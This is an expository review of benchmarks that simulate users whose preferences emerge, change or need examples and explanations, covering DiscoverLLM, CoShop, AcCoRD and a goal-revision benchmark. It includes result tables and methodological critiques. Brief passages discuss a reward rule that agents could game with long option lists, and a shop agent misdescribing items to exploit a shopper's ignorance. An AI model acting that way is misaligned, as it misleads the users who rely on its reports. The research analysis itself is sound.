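Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judges whether a message engages a requirement. If the message contains a draft or samples, the model checks whether any of them fully satisfies the requirement. If the message is only conversation, the model checks whether it raises that specific requirement. A question has to be as direct as "Should it be a cat?" to reveal "cat". A message with both a draft and a question counts as a draft, so the question has no effect. Similarly, in *AcCoRD* (2026), a later benchmark for shopping and travel agents, the user reveals some preferences only when the agent brings up the exact attribute,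 and deflects general questions. Saracay and colleagues treat explanations as a separate trigger.

The working simulator can move the user down several levels in one turn, although the formula suggests only one. Whenever a draft satisfies a requirement, Gemini also checks that requirement's children, so a poem about a tabby cat can reveal "pet", "cat" and "tabby cat" at once. However, Gemini checks only one tree per turn, the first with anything left to discover. If that tree concerns the subject, the agent gets no credit that turn for finding the right tone.

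Near misses also help the user discover a requirement, on the theory that people work out what they want partly by seeing what they don't want. If the user would like a cat, a dog is a near miss. Each requirement starts with a random threshold between 0 and 1, and each near miss scores 0.25. If the total score for a message exceeds the threshold, the requirement moves up one state, from undiscovered to emerging or from emerging to discovered, and the threshold returns to its starting value. Otherwise the threshold drops by that score, so repeated near misses eventually move the requirement up.

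Four near misses in one message therefore always move a requirement up a state, whatever its threshold. An agent could lead a user to "cat" with two messages that each list four other pets. Some people do choose this way, but the rule gives an agent a reason to produce long lists of options.

The user's replies depend on the goal state. If the draft fails a requirement that the user has discovered, the user says so directly. If only emerging requirements are unmet, the user hints at one without using its wording. If all the unmet requirements are undiscovered, the user may name the aspect that feels wrong but can't say how it should change, as in "not sure about the animal". The language model that writes these replies sees the undiscovered requirement, because it has to complain about the right aspect. It is instructed not to state the requirement, but it may not follow that instruction.

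### Three turns with one small tree

The agent's reward for each message is the number of requirements the user has just discovered, minus a penalty for length:

$$R(a_t) = |g_{t+1}| - |g_t| - \min\big(\lambda \max(0,\ n_t - \tau),\ 1\big)$$

Here $n_t$ is the length of the message in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For most of the training, $\tau$ is 250 and $\lambda$ is 0.001, so a message of 750 tokens loses half a point. The penalty never exceeds one point, so a very long message still gains more points than it loses if it reveals two requirements.

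Kim and colleagues illustrate their simulator with a tree that begins with "includes an animal". Below that is "includes a pet", which has two children, "cat" and "indoors". Suppose the user asks for a poem with an animal in it, the threshold is 0.6 for "cat" and 0.2 for "indoors", and all the agent's messages are short.

| Turn | Agent's message | Effect on the user | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks "What kind of animal would you like?" | Nothing changes. The user isn't sure. | 0 |
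| 2 | Writes four lines about a dog in a park | "Pet" is discovered. "Indoors" is emerging. The threshold for "cat" drops to 0.35. | 1 |
| 3 | Offers two openings: a dog asleep by a fire, and a cat watching the rain from a windowsill | "Cat" and "indoors" are discovered. | 2 |

The open question in the first turn achieves nothing, because the user hasn't yet realised that the animal should be a pet. The second turn's draft of a dog in a park has the wrong animal and setting, but it still helps. A dog is a pet, and the dog and the park are near misses for "cat" and "indoors". The user can now say that a pet is nice but the setting could perhaps be cosier. In the third turn, one suitable option is enough to let the user ask directly for the indoor cat from then on. If the second and third turns had been open questions like the first, the user would have made no progress, and the total reward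 would have been 0 instead of 3.

The example also shows how strict the simulator is. Plenty of people who ask for a poem with an animal in it already have a cat in mind and would say so when asked, but this simulated user can never have an unstated preference like that.

### Training agents to bring out requirements

To make training data, Kim and colleagues ran five-turn conversations based on 500 pieces of work in each of three areas: creative writing, technical writing (in fact news articles) and drawings in SVG, a format that describes pictures in code. At every turn, GPT-4o-mini, with no special instructions, and GPT-4.1, with instructions to explore options with the user, each wrote a reply. The conversation continued with the reply that had the higher reward.

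They then trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. In the main recipe, the model first learns to imitate the better conversations (supervised training), then learns from pairs of better and worse replies (preference training, or DPO). They then trained one version of Qwen further with a round of reinforcement learning against the simulator.

The main measure is a discovery score, based on 100 new pieces in each area. It leaves out requirements that every agent brought out and those that none did:

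$$\text{Discovery} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|g_T^{(i)}| - |g_{\text{all}}^{(i)}|}{|g_{\text{any}}^{(i)}| - |g_{\text{all}}^{(i)}|}$$

For piece $i$, $g_T$ contains the requirements discovered by the end of the conversation, $g_{\text{all}}$ contains those that every agent brought out, and $g_{\text{any}}$ contains those that at least one agent brought out. A requirement that is still emerging at the end counts as half. The scores, in per cent, were as follows.

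| Agent | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama, untrained with prompt | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| Llama, supervised and preference training | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, untrained | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, untrained with prompt | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, supervised and preference training | 44.0 | 47.5 | 42.6 |
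| Qwen, with reinforcement learning added | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

Training usually helped, by up to about 7 points over the better untrained version. It made no difference to Llama's technical writing, and the main recipe made Qwen worse at drawing until reinforcement learning reversed the decline. Kim and colleagues report improvements of over 10%, but these are relative figures for the best training recipe on each task, chosen after seeing the results.

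Discovering more of the user's requirements did not always lead to better work. At the end of each conversation, the agent wrote a complete final version, and GPT-5.1 judged what share of the most specific requirements it satisfied. No agent scored above 39%. In creative writing, the main training recipe raised Llama's discovery score by 4 points but lowered its satisfaction score from 30.0% to 28.4%. With supervised training alone, Llama discovered slightly less but satisfied 33.4%.

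The prompted models are a weaker comparison than they look, because their prompt tells the agent to ask for clarification whenever a request is unclear, and clarification is what this simulated user is least able to provide. Llama responded by asking questions the user couldn't answer, and its scores fell. Qwen tended to offer concrete options and did better. CollabLLM, an earlier version of Llama trained mainly to ask clarifying questions, also scored below untrained Llama in all three areas. A fairer test would have given the untrained models the instructions GPT-4.1 had when it produced the training data, which tell the agent to show users different directions and build the piece in small steps.

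Training changed how the agents behaved. Kim and colleagues sorted Qwen's creative-writing turns into those that offered a single version and those that offered several options or questions. Untrained Qwen offered a single version on all three turns in 91% of three-turn runs. In one conversation about a corporate fugitive who turns out to be the chief executive, it kept revising minor details while the user remained vaguely unhappy. The trained agent offered three directions, and the user settled on a cyberpunk setting with stolen technology. With supervised training alone, Qwen went too far the other way, offering several options or questions on all three turns in 43% of runs. The version with reinforcement learning alternated most evenly between exploring and refining, and it had the highest creative-writing score.

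One flaw of the discovery score is that it depends on which agents are compared. Suppose every agent brings out the same two of a story's ten requirements, and the agents together bring out seven. An agent that brings out four scores $(4-2)/(7-2)$, or 40%. If a stronger agent joins and brings out two that no other agent did, the same conversation scores $(4-2)/(9-2)$, or 29%. The published figures may show this effect. In the main comparison, the prompt raised untrained Qwen's creative-writing score from 35.2 to 39.0. In a smaller comparison of reward settings, the untrained model scored 38.8 and the prompted one 37.7. Fresh runs could explain some of that, but either way a discovery score has little meaning outside the comparison that produced it.

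### Changing the simulator

An agent might score well by learning the habits of one simulator, so Kim and colleagues tested the trained Llama with four altered versions of the simulator. One replaced Gemini with GPT-5.4-mini, another replaced it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a third let the user consider every tree at once, and the fourth tripled the weight of near misses. The trained agent led the best untrained or clarification-trained agent by about 3 to 4 points each time, close to its lead with the original simulator. It also beat the others on 50 pieces from categories it hadn't trained on, such as travel plans and research abstracts.

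These results make it unlikely that the gains depend on how Gemini simulates the user or on the exact weight given to a near miss. But all four versions kept the trees and the ban on voicing undiscovered requirements, so they can't show whether real users' goals develop this way.

A test with CollabLLM's simulator is more informative in one respect, because its user, much like the one in ColBench, has a complete goal from the start, in this case a reference article. An agent that had learned to stop asking questions might do badly with such a user. On 50 articles, the trained Llama's final documents overlapped most with the reference, scoring 0.274 on a standard measure of text overlap. Untrained Llama scored 0.239 and CollabLLM's own model 0.214. On 800 short questions, half of them ambiguous, the trained agent did about as well as CollabLLM. Learning to help users with unformed goals does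 not seem to have made the agent worse at helping users who know what they want.

### Seventy-five people and a writing task

Kim and colleagues also recruited 75 people online to write a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three agents: untrained Qwen, Qwen with the prompt, or Qwen after supervised and preference training. The participants chose a topic from a list, exchanged at least eight messages with the agent, and rated the interaction and the finished piece from 1 to 10.

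With the trained agent, 84% of people rated the interaction 8 or higher, compared with 80% for the untrained agent and 72% for the prompted one. If the groups were equal in size, these percentages correspond to 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so the trained and untrained agents differ by one person. A rough 95% interval for that difference runs from 17 percentage points worse to 25 better for the trained agent.

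Groups of 25 can reliably show only very large effects, such as a rise from 50% to about 86%. The untrained agent was already at 80%, which left hardly any room for an effect that large. Even if all 25 people had rated the trained agent 8 or higher, the difference would have just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (Fisher's exact test gives $p = 0.0502$). *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a study of experiments in language research, also warns that when comparisons this small do produce a significant improvement, the result is likely to exaggerate the true effect or even get its direction wrong.

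The trained agent also had higher average ratings, which use more of the data than a cut-off at 8. People were happier with it by the third turn, while the other two agents took longer to reach similar ratings. Participants' comments also fit the design. Some felt that the trained agent had anticipated what they were thinking. Others found its options overwhelming, and one complained that it had deleted an idea they had only asked it to adjust. Untrained Qwen carried out instructions reliably but produced generic writing.

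The study is encouraging, but Kim and colleagues go too far in concluding that the simulated improvements carry over to real users. In creative writing, the simulator ranked the prompted agent above the untrained one, but a larger share of people gave the untrained agent high ratings. The difference was only two people and could easily be chance, but the study still offers little support for the simulator's ranking. It also couldn't measure discovery, because nobody had a list of what the participants would come to want.

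### Preferences that people take back

Kim and colleagues used the conversations from this study to check the assumption that users never abandon a requirement once they have discovered it. A language model flagged possible reversals, and the researchers reviewed every flagged case by hand. They found true reversals in 4 of the 75 conversations (5.3%). One person switched from fantasy to something grounded in reality, and another asked for free verse but later wanted the poem to rhyme. In a further check, they found 11 conversations in which users moved back and forth between aspects of the piece. The simulator doesn't allow for this because it focuses on one tree at a time.

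Reversals were apparently uncommon in this setting, though 4 out of 75 is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 13%. The count misses any reversal that the language model failed to flag and any idea that a writer dropped without saying so. People also spent only about 15 minutes on a short piece for a small payment, whereas somebody writing a wedding speech over two weeks has far more time to change their mind.

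In one conversation in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), for example, a real user setting up a voice assistant asked for a female voice and accepted a Colombian one. After having problems with it, the user asked for a Mexican voice and faster speech. The simulated version of this user asked for the later choice as soon as voices came up, without first having the problems that led the real user to it.

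Kim and colleagues argue that allowing reversals would only make the task harder, and agents already find it hard enough. But reversals could also change which agents do best. In their simulator, an agent loses nothing by building the whole piece around the first preference the user confirms. If users could backtrack, an agent that keeps earlier versions and commits more slowly might well do better.

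### A dog that can only lead to a cat

*DiscoverLLM* has a more basic limit because it builds the tree from an existing piece. If that piece has a cat in it, a draft about a dog earns a quarter of a point towards "cat" but can never make the simulated user want a dog. Real people sometimes do change their minds this way. A writer who asked for a pet might read a good line about an old greyhound and build the rest of the poem around it.

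The agent's task is therefore closer to guessing a hidden text than Kim and colleagues' account of the creative process suggests. An agent gets no reward for an excellent idea that isn't in the tree, so it would learn to stop offering such ideas. Kim and colleagues correctly point out that the conversation still looks as if the user were constructing preferences, because the user can't mention a preference before the agent raises it.

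This limit is worth accepting. If the user could come to want whatever the agent showed, the experimenter would have no fixed list to count discoveries against, and an agent could do well by steering users towards whatever was easiest to write. The tree prevents both problems by fixing what the user will like before the conversation begins. *DiscoverLLM* makes the user's ignorance much more realistic than ColBench does, but in both, the right answer is a piece of work that somebody had already finished.

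## Preferences that need an example or an explanation

In Kim and colleagues' simulator, a suitable draft can bring out any requirement. Saracay and colleagues think that whether a draft can do this depends on the requirement. CoPref, the model behind their simulated shopper, therefore sorts product features into three kinds, according to whether the shopper needs a question, an example or an explanation before it can have a preference about them.

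### Search, experience and credence

The three kinds come from economics. In 1970, Phillip Nelson divided goods by when a buyer can judge them. According to *Search And Experience Goods* (Leahy, 2005), he defined search goods as those whose qualities buyers can determine before purchase, and experience goods as those whose qualities they can determine only afterwards. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer) uses clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. A shopper can inspect a coat in the shop but has to open the bottle to judge the wine.

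*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which a buyer can't evaluate even in normal use. For example, a driver whose car runs again after a repair knows that the problem is gone, but not whether the expensive new part was necessary.

These labels can also apply to single attributes, as they do in Wilde's survey *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) and in CoPref. One boot can have features of all three kinds, and the same feature can be of different kinds for different people.

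CoPref uses the economists' names but classifies features by what a buyer needs before having a preference, rather than by when a buyer can tell how good something is. Economists call clothes search goods because a buyer can judge them by looking. In CoPref, most features of a dress are experience features because the shopper has to look at a dress before knowing what to ask for.

### How the shopper's preferences grow

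If the shopper's hidden target item, $x^*$, is a boot with deep lugs on its sole, the shopper can come to want deep lugs but never shallow ones. The preference state $S_t$ is the set of features the shopper has a preference about at turn $t$. It serves as the goal state $g_t$, and the target's full feature set, $\mathcal{F}$, is the planted goal.

For each shopper, $\mathcal{F}$ divides into search features $\mathcal{F}_S$, experience features $\mathcal{F}_E$ and credence features $\mathcal{F}_C$. Let $Q_t$ be the features that the agent's message asks about, $X_t$ those it mentions when describing an item, and $L_t$ those it explains. The update rule is then roughly

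$$S_{t+1} = S_t \cup \big(\mathcal{F}_S \cap (Q_t \cup X_t \cup L_t)\big) \cup (\mathcal{F}_E \cap X_t) \cup (\mathcal{F}_C \cap L_t)$$

Any of the three actions can bring out a search feature. An experience feature needs an example, and a credence feature needs an explanation.

Suppose a novice hiker's target boot is a size 39, comes up over the ankle and has deep lugs. Size is a search feature for her, height is an experience feature and lug depth is a credence feature. At the start, she knows only that she wants hiking boots. The agent asks about all three features. She gives her size, says she isn't sure about the height, and asks what the different lug depths are and why they matter. Of the three features, only size is now in her preference state.

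The agent then shows her a low-cut boot and mentions its height, and she realises that she wants something higher. The boot doesn't have to be the right one, because the rule requires only that its description mention the relevant feature. Next, the agent writes a paragraph explaining that deep lugs grip mud and shallow ones suit hard paths, so she can now ask for deep lugs. If the agent had described only shallow treads, she would still have no preference, because an explanation counts only if the options it describes include the target value.

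CoPref's simulated shoppers always learn from one suitable action and never forget what they learned. Real people might need an explanation and then an example, or forget by the fifth message what they learned in the second. The simulated shoppers also never change their minds about what they want, for example by deciding against boots after seeing a pair of trail shoes.

### Twenty-five people shopping for a sweater

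Saracay and colleagues checked the idea with 25 people, recruited by word of mouth, whom they asked to imagine shopping for a sweater. Each answered ten questions about features such as price, neckline, material and shoulder style. They could state a preference, say they didn't care, ask to see examples, or ask for an explanation. Those who asked for help then had another chance to state a preference.

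Nobody could answer every question outright. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

This is reasonable evidence that the usual "expert" shopper is unrealistic, although the form may have encouraged people to admit uncertainty by listing two ways of saying "I'm not sure" under every question. It's weaker evidence for the rest of CoPref. Participants chose their own kind of help, and nobody who asked for an explanation received examples instead, so the study can't show that some features need an explanation and others an example. It also had no group that was asked the same question again without any help, and some people in such a group might have typed in a preference too.

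### Inferring feature types from old purchases

Saracay and colleagues built the CoShop benchmark with CoPref shoppers. It covers clothes from the retailer H&M, films from the MovieLens dataset and books from Goodreads, with 100 simulated users in each. Each user is based on a real person, and the target is an item that person recently bought, watched or read.

Nobody asked these people which features they understood, so Saracay and colleagues inferred the types from their histories. Suppose the target dress is black. The inference compares how common black is in the catalogue with how common it is among the customer's other purchases:

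$$s = \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{catalogue}}}{p_{\text{user}}}$$

If 10% of the catalogue is black but 40% of the customer's purchases are, $s$ is $-2$. A score below $-1$ makes colour a search feature, on the assumption that a customer has a settled preference for black if its share of their purchases is more than twice its share of the catalogue. A score from $-1$ up to 1 makes colour an experience feature. If black's share of the customer's purchases is half its share of the catalogue or less, or the customer has never bought black, colour is a credence feature.

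This measures habit, which is a poor guide to what people understand. For example, a customer who has never bought a yellow coat still knows what yellow is. The problem is clearest in the book catalogue, where the author's name is a credence feature for all 100 readers, so a simulated reader needs a paragraph of explanation before wanting a book by a particular author. In the film catalogue, 97 of the 100 viewers can't say whether they want a black-and-white film until the agent has described an example. Other classifications are more plausible. Passing the Bechdel test, a check on how a film portrays women, is a credence feature for everyone, and many viewers would need the test explained.

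The method also produces far more experience features than search features. The average clothing shopper has about 6 search features, 21 or 22 experience features and 9 credence features. An agent that only asked questions could therefore uncover at most about 17% of that shopper's preferences. In the book catalogue, the figure is 9%.

### Five turns, a search and a report

The agent has up to five turns of conversation, in which it can ask 20 questions and show ten items. It then searches the catalogue alone, looking at up to 250 items, and draws up a shortlist with a report on each item. The simulated user reads the reports and chooses an item, using only the preferences formed during the conversation.

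At the start, the user knows about four features. Saracay and colleagues say they stopped adding features just before a search could find the target among 250 results, although their appendix describes stopping just after. Either way, an agent can get quite close to the target from the opening message alone. The hard part is telling the target apart from the many other items that fit the request.

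Saracay and colleagues tested each agent in three conditions. In the first, the agent received the user's full preferences at the start. In the second, every feature was a search feature, so the agent could learn all the preferences by asking questions. The third used CoPref's mixture of features. This table gives the percentage of clothing users whose final choice was the target item in the June 2026 results.

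| Agent | Full preferences given | Questions suffice | Mixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 55 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 70 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86 | 68 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 84 | 56 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92 | 45 | 26 |

Across the three catalogues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% with full preferences and about 28% with mixed features. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when questions were enough and 27.7% when they weren't.

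A large part of Sonnet's fall came from having to ask for preferences at all. Its average dropped by about 43 points, to about 51%, in the condition where questions sufficed, and by another 24 points when there were preferences that needed an example or an explanation.

Saracay and colleagues conclude that the agents are good at finding items and fail because the conversation teaches users too little about what they want. The clothing results support this well, as do Sonnet's results in all three catalogues. The other models' results on films and books are much messier. Even when given every preference, GPT-5.2 led users to the right film only 31% of the time, the same as when it had to ask questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 exceeded its context limit in 96 of 100 runs on each of these catalogues with full preferences, and GPT-4.1 mini often never stopped searching. On books, GPT-4.1 mini scored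 17% with full preferences and 83% when it had to ask for them, a difference that can't reflect how hard the preferences were to learn.

### What the agents did with their turns

The agents' instructions described the three situations a user might be in and recommended a question, an example or an explanation for each. All five models asked questions and showed items, but none gave an explanation without being asked.

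Two published transcripts show models bringing out a credence feature, although Saracay and colleagues conclude that no model brought out any. When an agent's question touches on a credence feature, the simulated user asks for an explanation. In both transcripts, the simulated user is a woman whose target is a black cotton A-line dress with a frilled collar and a gathered waist, for under $40. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each asked her about fabric, explained the options when she asked, and learned that she wanted cotton.

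After that, the two conversations went differently. Sonnet asked a few more questions and stopped without showing her a single dress. Its summary recorded "no strong preference" about budget, though she simply hadn't formed one yet. GPT-5.2 asked 20 questions, several of them about whether she really meant no pockets, and then described six dresses in detail. All six were wrong, but from them she realised that she wanted a collar, a gathered waist, no stretch and a price under $40. The next search found her dress. (This was a longer run of ten turns. With the usual five, GPT-5.2 might have spent the whole conversation on questions.)

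In the main test, GPT-5.2 usually stopped early, ending 37% of its conversations after two turns. It used a fifth of its questions to confirm something users had already said. The smaller models used all their turns but often wasted them. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended items that didn't exist in 47% of its conversations. In 35% of its conversations, GPT-4.1 mini repeated what it had already said about an item when the user asked for more detail.

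Incomplete descriptions hurt the agents' performance. When automatic descriptions that mentioned every feature in the catalogue replaced the agents' own, GPT-4.1 mini brought out 61% of users' preferences instead of 44%, and its accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. However, the simulated user learns about each dress only from the agent's text. A person looking at a photograph would notice the collar whether or not the agent mentioned it, so a shopping assistant that shows pictures might avoid much of this problem.

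Access to the user's purchase history didn't help either. Saracay and colleagues describe the gains as minimal, but in their results both models they tested did worse with the history in all three catalogues. This is surprising, since the histories determined which features needed a question, an example or an explanation.

### Can the user recognise the right answer?

CoShop's main measure is team accuracy, the share of users who choose the target item from the agent's report. The agent can fail because it leaves the target off the shortlist or because the user doesn't recognise the target there. GPT-5.2 put the right item on the shortlist for 65% of clothing users, but only 56% chose it.

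To find out why, the experimenters repeated the final choice with complete, automatically generated descriptions in place of the agents' reports. This helped gpt-oss-120b a good deal and some of the others slightly. Also giving the users their full preferences improved the results further, and users then chose the target more often than the agent had ranked it first. Saracay and colleagues take this to show that a well-informed user chooses better than the agent. That is unsurprising, since a simulated user with the target's full list of features and a complete description of every item only has to match one list against another.

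Saracay and colleagues relate the measure to scalable oversight, because the shopper is a non-expert judging the work of a system that knows far more about the catalogue. But the agent can also teach the shopper enough to check its recommendations, and it must do some of this teaching as well as find the item to score highly on team accuracy.

The economics of credence goods suggests a problem with relying on that teaching. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes sellers who know what the customer needs and can profit from the customer's ignorance. A mechanic might charge for a part he never fitted, or fit one that the car didn't need. Asking for the old part back exposes the first trick, but it exposes the second only if the customer can tell whether the old part was faulty.

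A shop's agent could have similar reasons to exaggerate the benefits of expensive boots. CoShop can't detect this, because the agent's explanation never affects which value the shopper prefers. If the target boot has deep lugs, an agent could argue at length for shallow ones and mention deep ones in passing, and the shopper would still want deep lugs. Although the agent can misdescribe an item in its report, it can't talk the shopper into a bad preference. Team accuracy therefore shows whether the agent taught the user enough to recognise the answer, but it is little evidence of whether a real user would be right to trust the agent.

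There is also only one right answer per user, the item that a real person chose. If the agent finds a nearly identical dress and the user chooses it, that counts as a failure. Saracay and colleagues report another score, out of 100, which gives credit for similar items. On this score, GPT-5.2's users got 92 for clothing, compared with 68 for a random choice among items that matched the opening request. For books, the figures were 77 and 76, so an agent that knew little about the reader did barely better than chance.

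### When the user's first choice isn't available

CoPref's shopper always wants something that exists and never has to compromise. *AcCoRD*, from August 2026, covers compromise as well as discovery. Its agents either buy products from a catalogue of 1.2 million or book trips, choosing from about 14 options for each flight, hotel or other item. Each domain has 100 scenarios, with four types of preference.

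| Type | When the simulated user reveals it | Share in shopping | Share in travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard underspecified | When the agent asks about it directly | 57% | 44% |
| Soft underspecified | The user admits to being flexible once the agent reports difficulty meeting the first choice | 15% | 20% |
| Unachievable | The user offers a fallback once the agent says that the first choice is unavailable | 20% | 20% |
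| Triggered | When the agent brings up the specific attribute the user will want | 7% | 16% |

For example, a traveller's hard preference might be a firm budget, which they mention only when asked. A soft preference might be for a morning flight, with some willingness to leave at noon. A wish for a hotel pool is unachievable if no hotel has one, and the traveller may settle for a gym. A triggered preference might be for a room with a balcony, which the traveller mentions only after the agent describes such a room.

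The simulated user discloses hard preferences, while triggered ones imitate preferences that take shape during the task. Unachievable preferences are closer to ones that change, because the user gives up one requirement for another. But the experimenters write the fallback in advance and score the agent against it, so the answer key stays the same throughout the conversation.

The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how well the agent's purchases or bookings satisfied each type of preference. They cover only tasks the agent completed with the simpler of two prompts, which asks it to give a short reason before each action.

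| Agent and domain | Hard | Soft | Unachievable | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shopping** | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| **Travel** | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
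| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

*AcCoRD* describes triggered preferences as the hardest type for every model in both domains, but this is true only in shopping, where no model scored above 0.23 on them with this prompt. In travel, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse on unachievable preferences, and both GPT models scored almost the same on the two types. Only Llama did clearly worse on triggered preferences.

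The difference probably comes from the size of the search. An agent with 14 hotels to choose from can describe several of them, and is quite likely to mention the balcony. It might also happen to book a room with a balcony without learning that the traveller wanted one. An agent searching 1.2 million products is unlikely to do either. The shopping scores are also less precise than the 100 scenarios suggest, because those scenarios contain only about 35 triggered preferences. The simulator caused some of the failures, since in checks it revealed a triggered preference only about three-quarters of the time when it should have.

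*AcCoRD* also concludes that models handle underspecified preferences well, but high scores on these preferences don't show that the agents asked good questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 sent the user no messages in at least half of the shopping tasks it completed, yet it scored 0.71 on hard preferences. Many of these preferences must have been easy to satisfy by accident or to guess from the opening request.

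The second prompt was meant to make agents talk more. It required the agent to state before each step whether it was unsure about any of the user's preferences and, if so, to write to the user before doing anything else. This made little difference to the overall results of the GPT and Claude models. Llama and DeepSeek often kept asking until they ran out of turns, and Llama's completion rate in travel fell from 96% to 23%. With either prompt, no model satisfied every preference in more than 30% of scenarios. Telling agents to notice uncertainty may be a poor way to find triggered preferences, since an agent has no particular reason to be unsure about a balcony that nobody has mentioned.

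## Goals that are revised or replaced during the task

When a traveller moves a flight from Friday to Saturday, the answer key for Friday no longer applies, and writing a new key for every change would be slow and expensive. Tack and colleagues instead take a problem with a known answer, make it the user's final request, and invent an earlier part of the conversation in which the user had some details wrong or wanted something else. The original answer key therefore still applies, however much the goal changes along the way.

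### Writing the conversation backwards

GPT-5.1 does most of the writing. It splits the original problem into a task (what the user wants done) and the details needed to do it. It then makes up false values for some of the details, which the user states first and corrects later. For task switches, it invents an earlier task that shares some details with the real one and leads naturally to it. Repeating this step gives a longer chain, such as finding a place for an appointment, then finding a restaurant, then booking a table.

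The same model checks the results. A false value must replace the true one without adding anything, because the correction wouldn't remove the addition. For instance, "48 of her closest friends" is not an acceptable false version of "48". Details invented for an earlier task also mustn't change the answer to the final one. These checks miss some impossible details. In one published example, the user "corrects" a maths problem to say that a regular hexagon divides into eight equilateral triangles, when it divides into six.

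Tack and colleagues write the user's goal at turn $t$ as

$$\mathcal{I}_t = (f_t,\ C_t,\ C_t^{\text{rev}},\ y_t)$$

where $f_t$ is the task, $C_t$ is its details, $C_t^{\text{rev}}$ is the details the agent has heard so far, and $y_t$ is the right answer. The task and its details together make up the planted goal $G_t$.

A reveal is their name for disclosure:

$$f_t = f_{t-1}, \qquad C_t = C_{t-1}, \qquad C_{t-1}^{\text{rev}} \subseteq C_t^{\text{rev}}$$

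In a revision, at least one detail the agent has heard takes a new value:

$$f_t = f_{t-1}, \qquad |C_t^{\text{rev}}| = |C_{t-1}^{\text{rev}}|, \qquad \exists i:\ c_{i,t} \neq c_{i,t-1}$$

In a switch, the old and new tasks must share at least one detail:

$$f_t \neq f_{t-1}, \qquad C_{t-1} \cap C_t \neq \varnothing$$

A scheduler then decides what happens on each turn. With $g$ switches and $p$ revisions, a conversation needs at least $1 + g + p$ turns, and any turns left over go to reveals. The main rules are:

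- The first turn states a task and at least one detail.
- No turn contains two tasks, or both the false and the true value of a detail.
- The user switches tasks only after giving every detail of the current one.
- A false value comes before its correction, and an invented task comes before the task it leads to.
- By the last turn, the agent has heard every detail of the original problem, with its true value.

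The user's messages contain only what is new. By default they come from templates, and a revision opens with a phrase such as "Wait, I need to correct that". For web search tasks, a language model rewords each message to fit the agent's last reply, but the content stays the same.

### A restaurant example from first turn to last

Suppose the original problem reads: "A restaurant has 12 tables with 4 seats each. Forty people have booked for Friday. How many seats will be empty?" The answer is 8. The task is to count the empty seats, and the details are the tables and the bookings.

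Working backwards, the model might replace forty bookings with thirty. For the earlier task, it might have the user ask about Friday's takings, which also depend on the number of bookings. That question needs one new detail, the amount each person spends, which doesn't affect the number of empty seats. The opening message, one switch, one revision and two reveals make a conversation of five turns.

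| Turn | User's message | Change | Right answer at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How much will my restaurant take on Friday? Thirty people have booked. | Opening | Can't tell yet |
| 2 | I forgot to mention, they'll spend $25 each. | Reveal | $750 |
| 3 | Now let's think about this: how many seats will be empty? | Switch | Can't tell yet |
| 4 | One more thing, there are 12 tables with 4 seats each. | Reveal | 18 |
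| 5 | Wait, I need to correct that. Forty people have booked. | Revision | 8 |

An agent that ignores the correction answers 18. One that returns to the earlier task multiplies 40 by $25 and answers $1,000. Only the last reply counts towards the score, so a mistake about the $750 matters only if it leads to an error in that reply.

### Results on four benchmarks

In the main test, from July 2026, each conversation had up to seven turns: an opening message, two reveals, two revisions and two switches. The problems came from GSM8K (200 school maths problems), BIRD-SQL (100 database queries), BrowseComp+ (100 web search questions) and SWE-Bench Verified (50 software repairs). Each cell below gives the percentage correct when the full request came in one message, then the percentage correct when the request changed during the conversation.

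| Model | School maths | Database queries | Web search | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
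| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

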